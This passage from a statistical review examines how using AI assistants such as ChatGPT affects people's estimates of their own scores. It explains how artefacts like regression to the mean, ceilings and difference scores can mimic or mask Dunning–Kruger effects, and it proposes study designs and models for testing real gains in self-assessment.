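| Full trace, then answer | 55% | 81% | 79% |

In all five groups with AI, the estimated overall score is within about two percentage points of average confidence and far above the actual score. We would expect this if people estimated their score roughly by adding up their confidence in each answer. The match is partly a coincidence, because participants rated confidence on a slider from "unsure" to "certain", and a rating of 80 need not mean an 80% chance of being right.

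The correlations between individuals don't depend on the scale in this way, and they point in the same direction. In the ChatGPT studies, people with higher average confidence gave higher estimates, with correlations of 0.46 in Study 1 and 0.62 in Study 2, but the estimates correlated only 0.32 and 0.34 with actual scores. In the reasoning-trace experiment, the estimates were almost unrelated to the scores, with correlations of 0.10 or less that could be due to chance. With only ten questions and similar scores for most people, though, even good judges of their own performance would have shown a fairly weak correlation.

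The group without AI is the exception in the table. Its members estimated that they got 68% right, seven points below their average confidence. They may have lowered their estimate to allow for mistakes they hadn't noticed, or because they had a modest opinion of their own ability. Participants in Study 1 expected to get 58% right without help and about 80% with it. For ChatGPT users, initial expectations and confidence in individual answers were therefore similarly high, so neither gave them a reason to correct the other.

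People's confidence was only slightly lower on wrong answers than on right ones, so it gave them little help in estimating their overall score. The average AUC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance), was 0.62 in both ChatGPT groups and 0.61 in the no-AI group. Working with ChatGPT did not measurably change people's ability to tell which of their answers were wrong.

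Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests in the news release that people might judge their own performance more accurately if they questioned the AI more, because a single exchange gives them few clues about whether its answer is right. According to Aalto University, most users rarely sent more than one message per question. The 246 participants in Study 1 sent 11,944 messages, an average of 2.4 per question, so a minority must have sent many more. Neither study varied the number of messages, so nobody knows whether sending more would have improved the estimates.

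### Predicting a later score without AI

A doctor in training may care less about her score with AI than about how well she will do without it. Practising with AI could lead her to overestimate this, because a solution that is easy to follow can feel like one she could have produced. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, mention a school experiment by Bastani and others in which students practised mathematics with unrestricted access to ChatGPT. These students did better than others during practice but worse on a later exam without it, and didn't recognize that their performance had suffered.

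In their own experiment, 704 people in the UK practised ten fraction problems, predicted how many questions they would get right on a six-question test, and then took the test alone. Their predictions were about later, unassisted work, unlike the estimates in both sets of experiments by Fernandes and colleagues.

One group practised without AI. Four groups could use an AI assistant, which gave guidance by default and a complete answer only on request. The first of these four received nothing else. The second also received feedback after every problem, which described how the person had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice, and pointed out something in their own understanding that they might check. People in the third group earned fewer points for a right answer if they had asked for more help, and the fourth group had both the feedback and this scoring rule.

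The feedback roughly halved the odds that people would ask for a complete answer. It also raised the odds of getting a test question right by about 50%, though the 95% interval for the odds ratio (0.98 to 2.33) just includes 1, which would mean no effect. Maier and colleagues count this as a success because they had planned to test only for an improvement. The reward had no reliable effect on either outcome.

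The researchers found no significant differences between the five groups in the signed error of people's score estimates, or in how well people's confidence separated their right and wrong test answers. People who received feedback used the assistant differently, but there is no good evidence that they predicted their scores better. There is also no good evidence that access to the assistant made predictions worse.

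The experiment could have missed a real difference for several reasons. Luck has a large influence on a six-question test. If someone gets 65% of such questions right in the long run, and knows it, her estimate would still be off by about 0.9 questions on average. Most people also had little opportunity to be misled. In the group that had only the assistant, 31% never used it and 61% never asked for a complete answer. Everyone saw the correct solution after each practice problem, which is a good basis for a prediction for people who solved the problem themselves. The feedback was about people's use of the assistant, so it didn't train them to predict their scores.

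People had some sense of their unaided ability. Among those with access to the assistant, each additional point of confidence in doing the task without AI was associated with 2.4 times the odds of answering a test question correctly. More confident people also asked for complete answers less often. People can judge fairly well how they rank against others and still overestimate or underestimate their total score.

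### Whether people know how much they relied on the AI

To judge their own ability from an AI-assisted score, people need to know how much the AI contributed. In the product-rating experiment by Wang and colleagues, people often did not recognize that an AI summary had influenced them more than the reviews had. Ren (2026), in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, studied the same problem with 342 students at a Chinese university, who answered reasoning questions and evaluated information.

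The experiment used a judgment-first design. Two of the three groups discussed each question with ChatGPT in up to three turns before giving a final answer, and one of them also completed a short reflection exercise just before that answer. Ren compared how much students thought they had relied on ChatGPT with their reliance as measured from their answers and the chat records.

On Ren's measure of how well the two matched, students averaged 0.41 without the reflection exercise and 0.59 with it. Those who reflected also accepted incorrect advice 39.7% of the time, compared with 62.4% for those who did not. They were less inclined to take credit for their right answers while blaming ChatGPT or the task for their wrong ones. A short exercise can evidently make students more aware of an AI's influence, at least for the next few minutes. The experiment did not test whether they would then estimate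 their total scores more accurately.

Ren doesn't claim that becoming more aware of their reliance led students to resist bad advice. The two measures overlap, and awareness wasn't measured before the decision it might have influenced. The exercise may have made students reconsider the question, which would reduce their reliance whether or not they noticed it.

General questions about how carefully people monitor themselves seem to be much less informative. In the reasoning-trace experiment, participants completed a questionnaire about how they plan, monitor and evaluate their own thinking when they work with AI. Those who rated themselves higher tended to overestimate their scores slightly more (correlation 0.18). A hospital that wanted to know which of its doctors are aware of their reliance on an AI would learn little from such a questionnaire. It would do better to compare what the doctors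 report about particular cases with what they did.

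## How self-assessment can look better without being better

Suppose the medical student reads 20 X-rays alone, estimates that she got 15 right and gets 10. In the next phase she reads another 20 with an AI's help, estimates 15 again and gets 14. Her signed error falls from five to one because her score rose while her estimate stayed the same, so the large drop isn't evidence that she got better at assessing herself.

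If E is the self-estimate and P is the actual score, the signed error is E − P, so

*change in signed error = change in E − change in P*

For the student, the change is 0 − 4 = −4. Anything that raises scores more than estimates will reduce overestimation. This didn't happen in Study 2 by Fernandes and colleagues, where scores and estimates were higher with ChatGPT by about the same amount. If the ChatGPT users had failed to notice that it helped them, and so had given the same average estimate as the no-AI group, 13.6, their average signed error would have been only +0.3 and they would have looked almost perfectly calibrated.

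The same arithmetic can make people look worse. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, asked 665 economics students in Moscow to predict their grade, out of 100, halfway through a statistics exam. In three of the four years, the average grade was between 41 and 43, and students underestimated it by about three or four points. In 2017 the exam was harder, or the students less motivated, and the average grade fell to 33, which students overestimated by five points. But their average prediction was 38.5, within the range of the other years (37.5 to 39.3), so the apparent overconfidence came almost entirely from the lower grades.

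### Why low scorers seem to overestimate most

Suppose four students score 6, 10, 14 and 18 out of 20, and all of them guess 14 because it sounds like a decent result. Their signed errors are +8, +4, 0 and −4. The weakest student overestimates most and the best one underestimates, although the guesses contain no information about who did well.

This follows from subtracting the score. In a regression, the slope is the average change in one quantity for each additional point of another, and

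*slope of (E − P) on P = slope of E on P − 1*

If estimates are unrelated to scores, the signed error (estimate minus score) falls by a full point for each additional right answer. It stops falling only if estimates rise by a full point per right answer. We calculate from Fernandes and colleagues' published figures that estimates rose by 0.41 points per right answer in Study 1, and in Study 2 by 0.44 with ChatGPT and 0.29 without it. The signed error therefore fell by 0.59, 0.56 and 0.71 points respectively. The paper also reports correlations between signed error and score of −0.43, −0.42 and −0.54. These correlations follow from the spread of the scores, the spread of the estimates and the correlation between the two, so they add no evidence about low scorers.

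McIntosh and Della Sala (2022) compare this with height and weight in *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect*. The 25 shortest people in a group of 100 will on average rank higher for weight than for height because the two are imperfectly related, and no other explanation is needed.

Kruger and Dunning (1999) argued in *Unskilled and Unaware of It* that unskilled people carry a "dual burden" when they estimate their own ability, because the skills they lack are also the ones they would need to notice their mistakes. In their test of logical reasoning, the lowest-scoring quarter placed themselves at the 68th percentile but were at about the 12th.

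Krueger and Mueller (2002), in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?*, proposed a simpler explanation, that people's estimates of their own scores only loosely follow their actual scores and that most people think they are better than average. The first effect produces errors at both ends of the scale, and the second makes them larger at the bottom and smaller at the top. When Krueger and Mueller removed either effect from their data, the errors were no longer lopsided.

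If this is right, the lopsidedness should reverse on a task that people find discouraging. In our example, if all four students had guessed 8, their errors would have been +2, −2, −6 and −10, and the best student would have seemed to have the least insight. McIntosh and Della Sala describe an experiment by Burson and others that found this reversal with a hard quiz. The worst performers estimated their own performance fairly accurately and the best greatly underestimated theirs, which the dual burden can't explain.

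### Luck in the score

A test score also depends partly on luck. The people with the lowest scores include some who guessed badly that day, and they will probably do better next time. Researchers call this regression to the mean. Its size depends on the test's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people:

*expected next score = mean + reliability × (first score − mean)*

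If a test has a mean score of 12 and a reliability of 0.5, someone who scored 8 can expect to score 12 + 0.5 × (8 − 12) = 10 next time. Suppose a hospital chooses doctors who scored 8 for a trial of an AI system, and they estimate their score as 13 both before and during the trial. Their average signed error will fall from five to three even if the AI is useless. Doctors who scored 16 can expect 14 next time, so they would appear to become more overconfident if their estimates stayed the same.

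Luck can distort a single test too. An unlucky guess puts someone nearer the bottom group and also widens the gap between their estimate and their score. McIntosh and Della Sala call this "double-dipping", because researchers use one score both to rank people and to measure their error. Suppose estimates rise by 0.6 points for each point of true ability, so the signed error falls by 0.4. If the test's reliability is 0.5 and people don't notice their luck, estimates rise by only 0.3 points for each point on the test, and the signed error seems to fall by 0.7.

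In *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, Dunning (2022) replies that the effect remains when researchers avoid this problem. Feld and others sorted economics students by their grades in earlier courses instead of by the exam scores the students were estimating. The effect was somewhat smaller but still clear. Dunning and others also still found the effect after correcting for unreliable scores.

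Sorting by a separate score can even hide part of a real pattern. If that score also had a reliability of 0.5, the signed error in our example would seem to fall by only 0.2 points for each additional point on it, half the true figure. Luck therefore can't explain all of the pattern, but this doesn't explain why estimates follow ability so loosely.

### The dispute over insight

In a second reply, *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect*, McIntosh and Della Sala (2022) agree that the pattern is strong and survives these corrections, but deny that it shows any special lack of insight among the weakest performers. Dunning points out that the misjudgments exist whatever produces them. Among more than 1,100 medical students, those who got a D+ or lower on a final exam had expected a B− on average. A hospital has reason to worry about such misjudgments even if the explanation is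 purely statistical.

Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, tested whether less able people judge their own ability less accurately than regression to the mean alone would predict. If they do, their estimates should scatter more widely around the regression line, or the line should bend. Among 929 people who rated their own intelligence, the line was straight and the amount of scatter was almost unrelated to measured intelligence (a correlation of −0.05).

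Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, argues that this result may depend on how the ratings were converted. Participants marked one of 25 columns, and the researchers turned these into IQ scores in equal steps. Column 20 became an IQ of 135, which only about 1% of people exceed. But someone who marks column 20 of 25 probably means they are ahead of about 80% of people, which is an IQ of about 112. Column 10 became 85, but by Hiller's reading it should be about 95. The conversion would therefore make overestimation look too small among less able people and too large among the most able. Hiller did not reanalyse the data and admits that this reading is an assumption. *Still no Dunning-Kruger effect* (2023) replies that one study with percentile ratings also largely failed to support the effect.

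Measuring insight directly avoids the problem of converting a single rating. McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, gave 151 students and graduates 48 visual reasoning puzzles to measure their skill, then 90 more on which they rated their confidence in each answer. Poor performers' ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well, but their M-ratios were no lower, which means they used the information they had just as efficiently. They were also less confident than good performers, yet they still overestimated their overall scores the most. Differences in actual scores accounted for nearly all of this pattern.

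McIntosh and Della Sala describe an earlier experiment in which overestimation depended on people's scores. People tried to hit dots on a touchscreen, and the less accurate ones overestimated their success more. The researchers then gave less accurate people larger dots and more accurate people smaller ones, so that everyone hit about half. The difference in overestimation disappeared, although the less accurate people were still worse at judging individual attempts.

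The best evidence for the dual burden comes from Jansen and others, who tested more than 3,500 people in each of two studies. Dunning notes that their best-fitting model assumed that poor performers were worse at judging their own answers. McIntosh and Della Sala respond that this assumption improved the fit only slightly, and that the improvement couldn't be seen when Jansen and others divided people into four groups by score. Weak performers may well have somewhat less insight, but group averages like these can't show it. A change in the averages when people use AI is equally poor evidence that their insight has changed.

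### When AI makes scores more alike

When scores span a narrower range, as they did with ChatGPT in Study 2, several measures of self-assessment change even if people judge themselves as they did before.

Suppose four students score 6, 10, 14 and 18 alone, and 10, 11, 13 and 14 with an AI. The average is 12 both times, and each student estimates their own score as 12 both times. Their average signed error is zero in both phases, but their average absolute error falls from 4 to 1.5. They look much better at judging themselves because their scores are closer together, and so closer to the 12 they all estimate.

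A narrower range of scores tends to lower the correlation between estimates and scores, which makes people look worse at judging their own performance. Suppose estimates rise by half a point for each point of score, with random scatter that has a standard deviation of three points. If scores have a standard deviation of 3.6, as they did without AI in Study 2, the correlation is 0.51. If the standard deviation is 2.4, as it was with ChatGPT, the correlation is 0.37. In the actual data, the correlation was slightly higher with ChatGPT (0.34) than without it (0.25), though a difference this small could be due to chance.

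The narrower range also flattens the Dunning–Kruger pattern. If two people in Study 2 scored one standard deviation below and above their group's average, their signed errors would differ by about 5.1 points without AI and 2.7 points with ChatGPT, based on the slopes given earlier. The change in the spread of scores alone would have reduced the difference to 3.5 points.

In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, Koch (2026) interprets the flatter pattern as a sign that AI "decouples" self-assessment from competence, because people judge themselves by the polished work they produce with it. People may do this, but more than half of the flattening can be explained without this effect.

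When scores are this close together, much of the ranking depends on luck. If everyone in the ChatGPT group had had a 67% chance of answering each question correctly, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of 2.1 points, close to the 2.4 observed. That is an upper limit on the spread due to luck, because the questions differed in difficulty. In Study 1, everyone in the second group scored 14, everyone in the third 15 and everyone in the highest 16, so one lucky guess could move a person up a group.

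The Bayesian model that Fernandes and colleagues used makes some allowance for luck. Its noise value is 1 if estimates follow skill fully and higher if they follow it less closely. In Study 2 the value was 1.53 without AI (95% interval 1.18 to 1.96) and 1.13 with ChatGPT (0.93 to 1.36). They concluded that the effect disappeared with ChatGPT because 1.13 is not clearly above 1, but the interval reaches 1.36, so a weaker effect may have remained.

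### Ceilings and floors

Nobody can estimate more than 20 out of 20. Suppose the student always feels that she scored six points higher than she did. When she scores 10, she estimates 16. When an AI raises her score to 18, she estimates 20 because she cannot estimate 24. Her signed error falls from six points to two, although she is as inclined to overestimate as before.

The limits of a grading scale can also create a Dunning–Kruger pattern from errors that are the same for everyone. Suppose every student misjudges their grade by ten points and is equally likely to guess too high or too low. Students who score 95 out of 100 will predict 85 or, because of the limit, 100. Their average prediction is 92.5, so they seem to underestimate themselves. Students who score 5 will predict 0 or 15, an average of 7.5, so they seem to overestimate themselves.

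Magnus and Peresetsky built a model on this idea and concluded that the Dunning–Kruger effect is a statistical artefact that needs no psychological explanation. One version of their model fits the Moscow students' predictions almost perfectly, but only with random errors that have a standard deviation of about 30 points, while the actual differences between predictions and grades had a standard deviation of 13. With errors close to that size, the model fits less well for students with high grades. Only 14% of the grades were above 60, so few students were near the upper limit. Limits can produce the pattern, but they probably don't explain all of it in this class.

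The limit on how much people can overestimate their scores matters more when AI raises those scores. The highest scorers in Study 1 by Fernandes and colleagues got 16 of 20 right, so they could overestimate by at most four, while someone who got 10 right could overestimate by ten.

### Errors that cancel out

Signed errors can cancel out across people, just as overconfidence and underconfidence can across one person's answers. Suppose two students both overestimate their scores by four points when working alone. With an AI, one overestimates by six because she trusts it too much, and the other underestimates by six because she distrusts it. Their average signed error falls from four to zero, even though each student's estimate is less accurate.

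Over all four years, the Moscow students underestimated their grades by an average of only 1.2 points. But the standard deviation was 13, so a typical student was wrong by about 10 points, assuming the errors were roughly bell-shaped.

### Estimating the AI's score instead of one's own

A person can also estimate her score correctly by knowing how good the AI is. If the student copies every answer from an AI and has read that it gets 75% of such X-rays right, she will estimate 15 out of 20 and be about right, even if she never looked at an X-ray.

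Participants in Study 1 overestimated ChatGPT's score by about four points, and using it had probably improved their opinion of it. Among the 59 people who scored 14, the average estimate of ChatGPT's score was 16.5 before the task and 17.7 afterward. Telling participants ChatGPT's true score might have lowered their estimates of their own scores by several points without making them any better at judging an answer, and in an experiment this could easily pass for better self-assessment.

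Such an estimate is arguably self-knowledge. Participants were asked about their score with the AI, and someone who knows that she copied the AI's answers, and how accurate the AI is, knows something true and useful about her work. A hospital could use such estimates from its doctors to predict how many errors they will make with an AI.

But anyone who copied the same AI could give the same estimate. It doesn't help her find the five X-rays she probably got wrong, and it will mislead her if the hospital changes the AI or she has to work without it. To make the estimate, all she needs to know about herself is that she copied. If she had overruled the AI on six X-rays, she would also need to judge how well she did on those. Her estimate is best described as knowing how accurate the AI is and how much she relied on it, which is different from knowing how well she reads X-rays.

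### Other differences between phases

AI is rarely the only thing that changes between phases. People usually get better with practice, for example. Suppose the student scores 10 alone, 14 with the AI and 12 when she works alone again, and estimates 15 each time. Her signed errors are five, one and three. Practice could have raised her unaided score by two points without the AI, so the drop in her error from five to three doesn't show that working with the AI gave her a lasting improvement in self-knowledge.

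The items may also differ in difficulty between phases. Moore and Healy (2008) found in *The Trouble with Overconfidence* that people overestimate their performance on difficult tasks and underestimate it on easy ones. If the X-rays in the AI phase are easier, that alone could reduce overestimation or even turn it into underestimation.

Feedback can improve an estimate without improving the judgment behind it. A student who learns that she got 10 right in the first phase can estimate 10 for the next set without thinking about her answers. Feedback can also give people information about what they did. Dunning describes a class of 95 medical students learning resuscitation, 36 of whom failed. Before watching a video of their performance, only three of the 36 recognized that they had failed. Afterward, 17 did. This doesn't show whether they would judge their next attempt better without a video.

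Even asking the same question repeatedly can change the answers. Someone who has estimated her score once may start counting the answers she is unsure of in the next phase, with or without an AI. The Moscow students made predictions at three exams a year and earned a bonus point if they were within three points of their grade. Magnus and Peresetsky used only the second exam. At the first, students might not yet have appreciated the value of a careful prediction. By the third, many were choosing predictions that could help them pass, rather than predicting the grade they expected. They needed a 25 to pass, so they predicted a number between 21 and 27. If they then scored 24, the bonus point would raise their grade to 25.

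## Testing whether a gain in self-assessment is real

After a hospital gives its doctors an AI system, their estimates of their own scores may move closer to their actual scores. Before concluding that the doctors have become better at judging their own performance, the hospital has to rule out practice, luck, easier scans and the other explanations from the previous section. The steps below do this in the order a researcher would take them.

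| Step | False explanation it removes |
|---|---|
| Assign people at random to an AI group and a no-AI group, with the same phases | practice, repeated questions, regression to the mean |
| Rotate item sets of similar difficulty between phases | easier items in the AI phase |
| Ask separately about the score alone, the score with AI and the AI's own score | better knowledge of the AI's accuracy |
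| Report estimates, scores and absolute errors separately | higher scores, errors that cancel out |
| Compare how closely estimates follow scores in each group | a narrower range of scores |
| Correct for luck and for the limits of the scale | unlucky low scorers, ceilings |
| Shuffle the estimates between people | estimates that fit the group but not the individual |

### Designing the study

The hospital should test both groups in three phases. Everyone first reads a set of X-rays alone. In the middle phase, only the AI group sees the AI's suggestions, and in the last phase everyone works alone again. The doctors estimate their scores after each phase. In this hypothetical result, each cell gives the average estimate and then the average score out of 20.

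| | Alone | Middle phase | Alone again |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI group | 15 / 10 | 15 / 14 | 15 / 12 |
| No-AI group | 15 / 10 | 15 / 11 | 15 / 12 |

The AI group's signed error falls from five to three between the first and last phases, as the student's did in the previous section. The no-AI group's error falls by the same amount, so practice is enough to explain the change. Random assignment also spreads regression to the mean and the effect of repeated questions evenly across the groups. That balance becomes less reliable if researchers later exclude many more people from one group than from the other.

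The X-rays in each phase should be about equally difficult. Researchers can prepare three sets, A, B and C, and give a third of each group the order ABC, a third BCA and a third CAB. Each set then appears equally often in every phase, so any remaining differences in difficulty balance out. Participants should not learn their scores until the end.

After each phase, the doctors should estimate how many X-rays they would get right alone, how many with the AI, and how many the AI would get right by itself. If a doctor's estimate of her assisted score improves only because she has learned how accurate the AI is, her estimate of the AI's score will improve too, but her estimate of her unaided score won't.

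Fernandes and colleagues asked all three questions in Study 1. Participants thought they would have solved 11.6 questions alone, but nobody in that study worked without ChatGPT. We therefore have no true score to compare with that estimate and can't say whether it was too high or too low.

### Estimates and scores before their difference

Researchers should report the average estimate and the average score for every group and phase before they subtract one from the other to get the signed error. If that error shrank but the estimates didn't change, the change came from the scores. They should also report the average absolute error, in case overestimates and underestimates cancelled out.

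The averages don't show whether people who scored higher also gave higher estimates. A regression can test this:

*E = b₀ + b₁ × P + b₂ × AI + b₃ × (P × AI)*

E is the estimate, P is the score, and AI is 1 for people in the AI group and 0 for the others. Without AI, the estimate rises by b₁ for each additional right answer. With AI, it rises by b₁ + b₃, so a positive b₃ means that estimates follow scores more closely with AI. A study with several phases also needs terms for each phase and its interactions, and a term for each person, because a doctor who is optimistic in one phase tends to be optimistic in the others.

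For Study 2, the slopes from the previous section give b₁ = 0.29 and b₃ = 0.15. We calculate a 95% interval for b₃ of about −0.06 to 0.37. The estimates may have followed scores more closely with ChatGPT, but this comparison doesn't establish it because the interval includes zero.

b₂ compares people who used the AI with people who got the same score without it, so it doesn't measure the effect of AI on estimates. A doctor who got 12 right with the AI might have got only 9 alone, and the regression compares her with a stronger doctor who got 12 without help. The effect of AI on the average estimate should come from comparing the group averages.

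Estimates at the limit of the scale need separate treatment, because the limit would otherwise make people who score near it look well calibrated. A tobit model, which Magnus and Peresetsky used for exam grades, treats an estimate of 20 out of 20 as "20 or more".

### Correcting for luck

If people don't notice how luck affected their scores, researchers can correct for it with a simple formula:

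*slope on true skill = slope on the test score ÷ reliability of the test*

In the previous section's example, where the reliability was 0.5, this turns the slope of 0.3 back into 0.6.

Fernandes and colleagues don't report the reliability of their test, but a standard formula called KR-21 gives a lower limit for it:

*reliability ≥ n ÷ (n − 1) × [1 − M × (n − M) ÷ (n × SD²)]*

Here n is the number of questions, M is the average score and SD is the standard deviation of the scores. For Study 2, ignoring sampling error, this gives at least 0.64 without AI and at least 0.27 with ChatGPT.

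| Study 2 | Slope on the test score | Lowest reliability | Possible slope on true skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.45 |
| With ChatGPT | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.44 to 1.66 |

A slope of 1 means people overestimate by the same amount whatever their skill, so there is no Dunning–Kruger pattern. Without AI, the slope stays well below 1 even after the largest correction, so luck can't explain the whole pattern. With ChatGPT, luck might explain all of it or only a little. KR-21 assumes all questions are equally hard, which is especially doubtful when most people copy an AI that reliably gets some questions right and others wrong. Individual answers would give a better estimate of reliability, and Fernandes and colleagues have put their data online.

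Researchers can sort people by their score on the odd-numbered questions and measure their self-assessment error on the even-numbered ones. This avoids using the same score for both, as the usual method does. *Less-Intelligent and Unaware* and *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* both discuss criticism of that method. People should ideally estimate their score on each half separately. If they gave only one estimate for the whole test, researchers can use half of that estimate instead.

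Sorting by a separate but unreliable score can hide part of a real pattern, as the previous section explained. The two halves can also correct for this. Suppose people who get one more odd question right estimate their score on the even questions 0.3 points higher and actually score 0.5 points higher. The corrected slope is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. This method gives the same answer as dividing by the reliability, without calculating the reliability separately.

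### What a difference score assumes

A researcher who analyses only the signed error makes an assumption that is easy to miss. Suppose she uses this equation to compare the groups:

*E − P = c₀ + c₁ × AI*

If we move P to the other side, we get

*E = c₀ + 1 × P + c₁ × AI*

The subtraction fixes the slope of estimates on scores at 1, although in Study 2 the slope was 0.29 without AI. In a randomised study, c₁ is still the average effect of AI on signed error, but it can't separate AI's effect on estimates from its effect on scores.

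The assumption does more harm when researchers use the difference to predict something else. Suppose a hospital finds that doctors who overestimate their scores accept more wrong AI suggestions. It might then train them to be more modest. But perhaps weaker doctors accept more wrong suggestions, whatever they estimate their scores to be. If each additional point of score lowered the acceptance rate by two percentage points, and estimates and scores varied as they did in the no-AI group of Study 2, a regression on the difference between estimate and score would still associate each point of overestimation with 0.8 percentage points more acceptance.

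To find this out, the hospital can enter the estimate and the score separately:

*acceptance = b₀ + b₁ × E + b₂ × P*

If overestimation itself matters, b₁ and b₂ should be equal in size and opposite in sign. In the example, b₁ would be zero and b₂ would be −2.

Large errors in either direction might matter too, for instance if doctors who misjudge themselves both ways use the AI badly. The squared error (E − P)² equals E² − 2EP + P², so it also hides assumptions. Polynomial regression tests them by including every term:

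*acceptance = b₀ + b₁E + b₂P + b₃E² + b₄EP + b₅P²*

If only the squared error matters, b₁ and b₂ should be zero, b₅ should equal b₃, and b₄ should equal −2b₃. Researchers can fit the equation with and without these restrictions and test whether the restricted version fits much worse.

Squared terms can also test for the bend that Gignac and Zajenkowski looked for as a sign of a special problem among weak performers. In *What Replication Couldn't Tell Us*, Danvers describes simulations in which a real Dunning–Kruger effect produces both this bend and uneven scatter.

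Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, found such a bend. They gave 3,515 people a grammar test and 3,543 a test of logical reasoning, each with 20 questions. On both tests, a curve fitted the estimates significantly better than a straight line. Ceilings and guessing can also bend the line, so a bend doesn't prove that weak performers have less insight. This is one reason to model how people arrive at their estimates.

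### How Jansen and colleagues model an estimate

Jansen and colleagues model a person as a statistician who estimates her own ability from her answers. Before the test, her belief about her ability θ is a bell curve with mean μ, where a high μ means she is optimistic. She also has a belief about the difficulty β of each question.

The next part of the model is the probability of a right answer:

*p = g + (1 − g) ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − β))*

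Each question had five options, so g, the chance of guessing correctly, is 1/5. Someone whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 60% chance of answering it correctly.

But she doesn't know for certain which of her answers are right. The parameter ε is the probability that she is mistaken about an answer, so the chance that she believes it is right is

*(1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p)*

With an ε of zero she always knows, and with an ε of 0.5 she might as well toss a coin.

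She then uses Bayes' rule to update her belief about her ability. Suppose she considers only two possible abilities, 1 (high) and −1 (low). If she always knows when she is right, a right answer to a question of average difficulty favours the high ability by 1.9 to 1. If ε is 0.4, an answer she believes is right favours it by only 1.15 to 1. She learns less from her answers, so her estimate stays closer to what she believed before the test. Finally, the model converts her new belief into an expected score out of 20.

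Weak performers in this model overestimate their scores, and strong ones tend to underestimate theirs, even if everyone has the same ε. Changing μ moves all the estimates up or down, while changing ε makes the line steeper or flatter. To represent Kruger and Dunning's explanation, Jansen and colleagues let ε depend on the score:

*ε = ε₀ − α × (score ÷ 20)*

If α is above zero, weak performers are worse at judging whether their answers are right. In the best fit for the logic test, ε₀ was 0.5 and α was 0.15. With those values, someone who got 5 questions right would misjudge about 46% of her answers, and someone who got 15 right would misjudge about 39%.

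This version fitted better than the one with the same ε for everyone, by a margin far too large to be due to chance. But it reduced the squared error of the predictions by only 1.6% on the logic test and 1.0% on the grammar test. We calculate that it explains only about 5% of the variation in people's estimates on the logic test. Jansen and colleagues note that a narrower belief about one's ability before the test has much the same effect as a higher ε, so the 46% and 39% are not direct measurements of how often people misjudged their answers.

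An experiment with AI could use this model to see what had changed. If AI only made people expect a higher score, μ should rise and the slope should stay about the same. If AI made them better at judging their answers, ε should fall. Researchers would first have to adapt the model, because an assisted score also depends on the AI's ability.

### The model behind the ChatGPT result

Fernandes and colleagues used a different model, based on a tutorial by Nathaniel Haines. It also starts with a latent skill θ for each person, meaning a skill that we can't observe directly. The person's chance of answering a question correctly is Φ(θ), the share of a normal curve below θ, and the score follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 20 tosses of a biased coin. The estimate follows another binomial distribution, with the probability

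*Φ((θ + b) ÷ σ)*

The bias b is how much a whole group overestimates. The parameter σ, which Fernandes and colleagues call "metacognitive noise", pulls estimates toward the middle, so they vary less with skill. It doesn't add random errors, despite its name. The model also treats an estimate of 20 as "20 or more".

In Study 2, b was 0.75 and σ was 1.53 without AI, while b was 0.63 and σ was 1.13 with ChatGPT. The formula then predicts these average estimates for people at three levels of skill:

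| Expected score | Estimate without AI | Estimate with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.4 (+5.4) | 9.7 (+4.7) |
| 10 | 13.8 (+3.8) | 14.2 (+4.2) |
| 15 | 16.5 (+1.5) | 17.5 (+2.5) |

For Fernandes and colleagues, a Dunning–Kruger effect requires b above 0 and σ above 1. In both studies, only the first condition held with ChatGPT, so they concluded that the effect had disappeared. In the predictions above, low scorers with ChatGPT still overestimate more than high scorers do. Part of that difference would remain even if σ were exactly 1, because estimates can't go above 20.

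This conclusion could be affected by the model's assumption that everyone in a group has the same bias, which leaves out the possibility that some people are simply more optimistic than others. With an average estimate of 17.1, the binomial distribution has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, but the ChatGPT users' estimates had a standard deviation of 3.2. The model can attribute the rest only to differences in skill, so it may treat optimists as skilled. σ may therefore depend partly on how widely the estimates vary, not just on how well they follow the scores. Researchers could check this by giving each person a separate bias in the model and seeing whether σ stays close to 1.

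### Shuffling the estimates

A simpler test needs no model. If people know something about their own scores, their estimates should fit those scores better than they fit other people's. To check this, we can shuffle the estimates among people at random and see whether the average absolute error rises.

| Doctor | Score | Own estimate | Absolute error | Shuffled estimate | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
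| 1 | 8 | 10 | 2 | 14 | 6 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| 3 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 14 | 16 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| 5 | 16 | 14 | 2 | 16 | 0 |
| Average | 12 | 12 | 1.6 | 12 | 3.2 |

In this shuffle, the average error doubles from 1.6 to 3.2, which is also the average over all 120 possible orders. The doctors' estimates therefore fit their own scores better than expected by chance. But 17 of the 120 orders, or 14%, give an error of 1.6 or less, so with only five doctors the result could easily be luck. If the actual error were no lower than the average for the shuffled orders, this test would provide no evidence that the estimates contained information about individual doctors.

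If random noise can produce a pattern, the pattern alone is poor evidence of a psychological effect, but the effect may still exist. An article from McGill University takes a similar idea too far by arguing that an effect isn't real if random noise can reproduce it.

The shuffle test can also fail when everyone overestimates, which is common in this research. Suppose the same doctors had each scored six points lower and estimated two points higher. Their scores would range from 2 to 10 and their estimates from 10 to 18, so no estimate would be below anyone's score. The average absolute error would then be 8 however the estimates were shuffled, even though they would rank the doctors as well as before. Subtracting the average signed error, here 8, from every estimate before shuffling fixes this. The error is then 1.6 again, and shuffling raises it to 3.2 on average.

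We can't shuffle the estimates in Study 2 without the individual data, but we can calculate the average result if we use squared errors. Shuffling raises the average squared error by twice the covariance of estimates and scores, which is their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. After we subtract each group's average overestimation and take the square root, the typical error rises by about 0.7 points in each group, from 3.3 to 4.0 with ChatGPT and from 4.8 to 5.5 without AI. Participants in both groups therefore knew something about their own scores.

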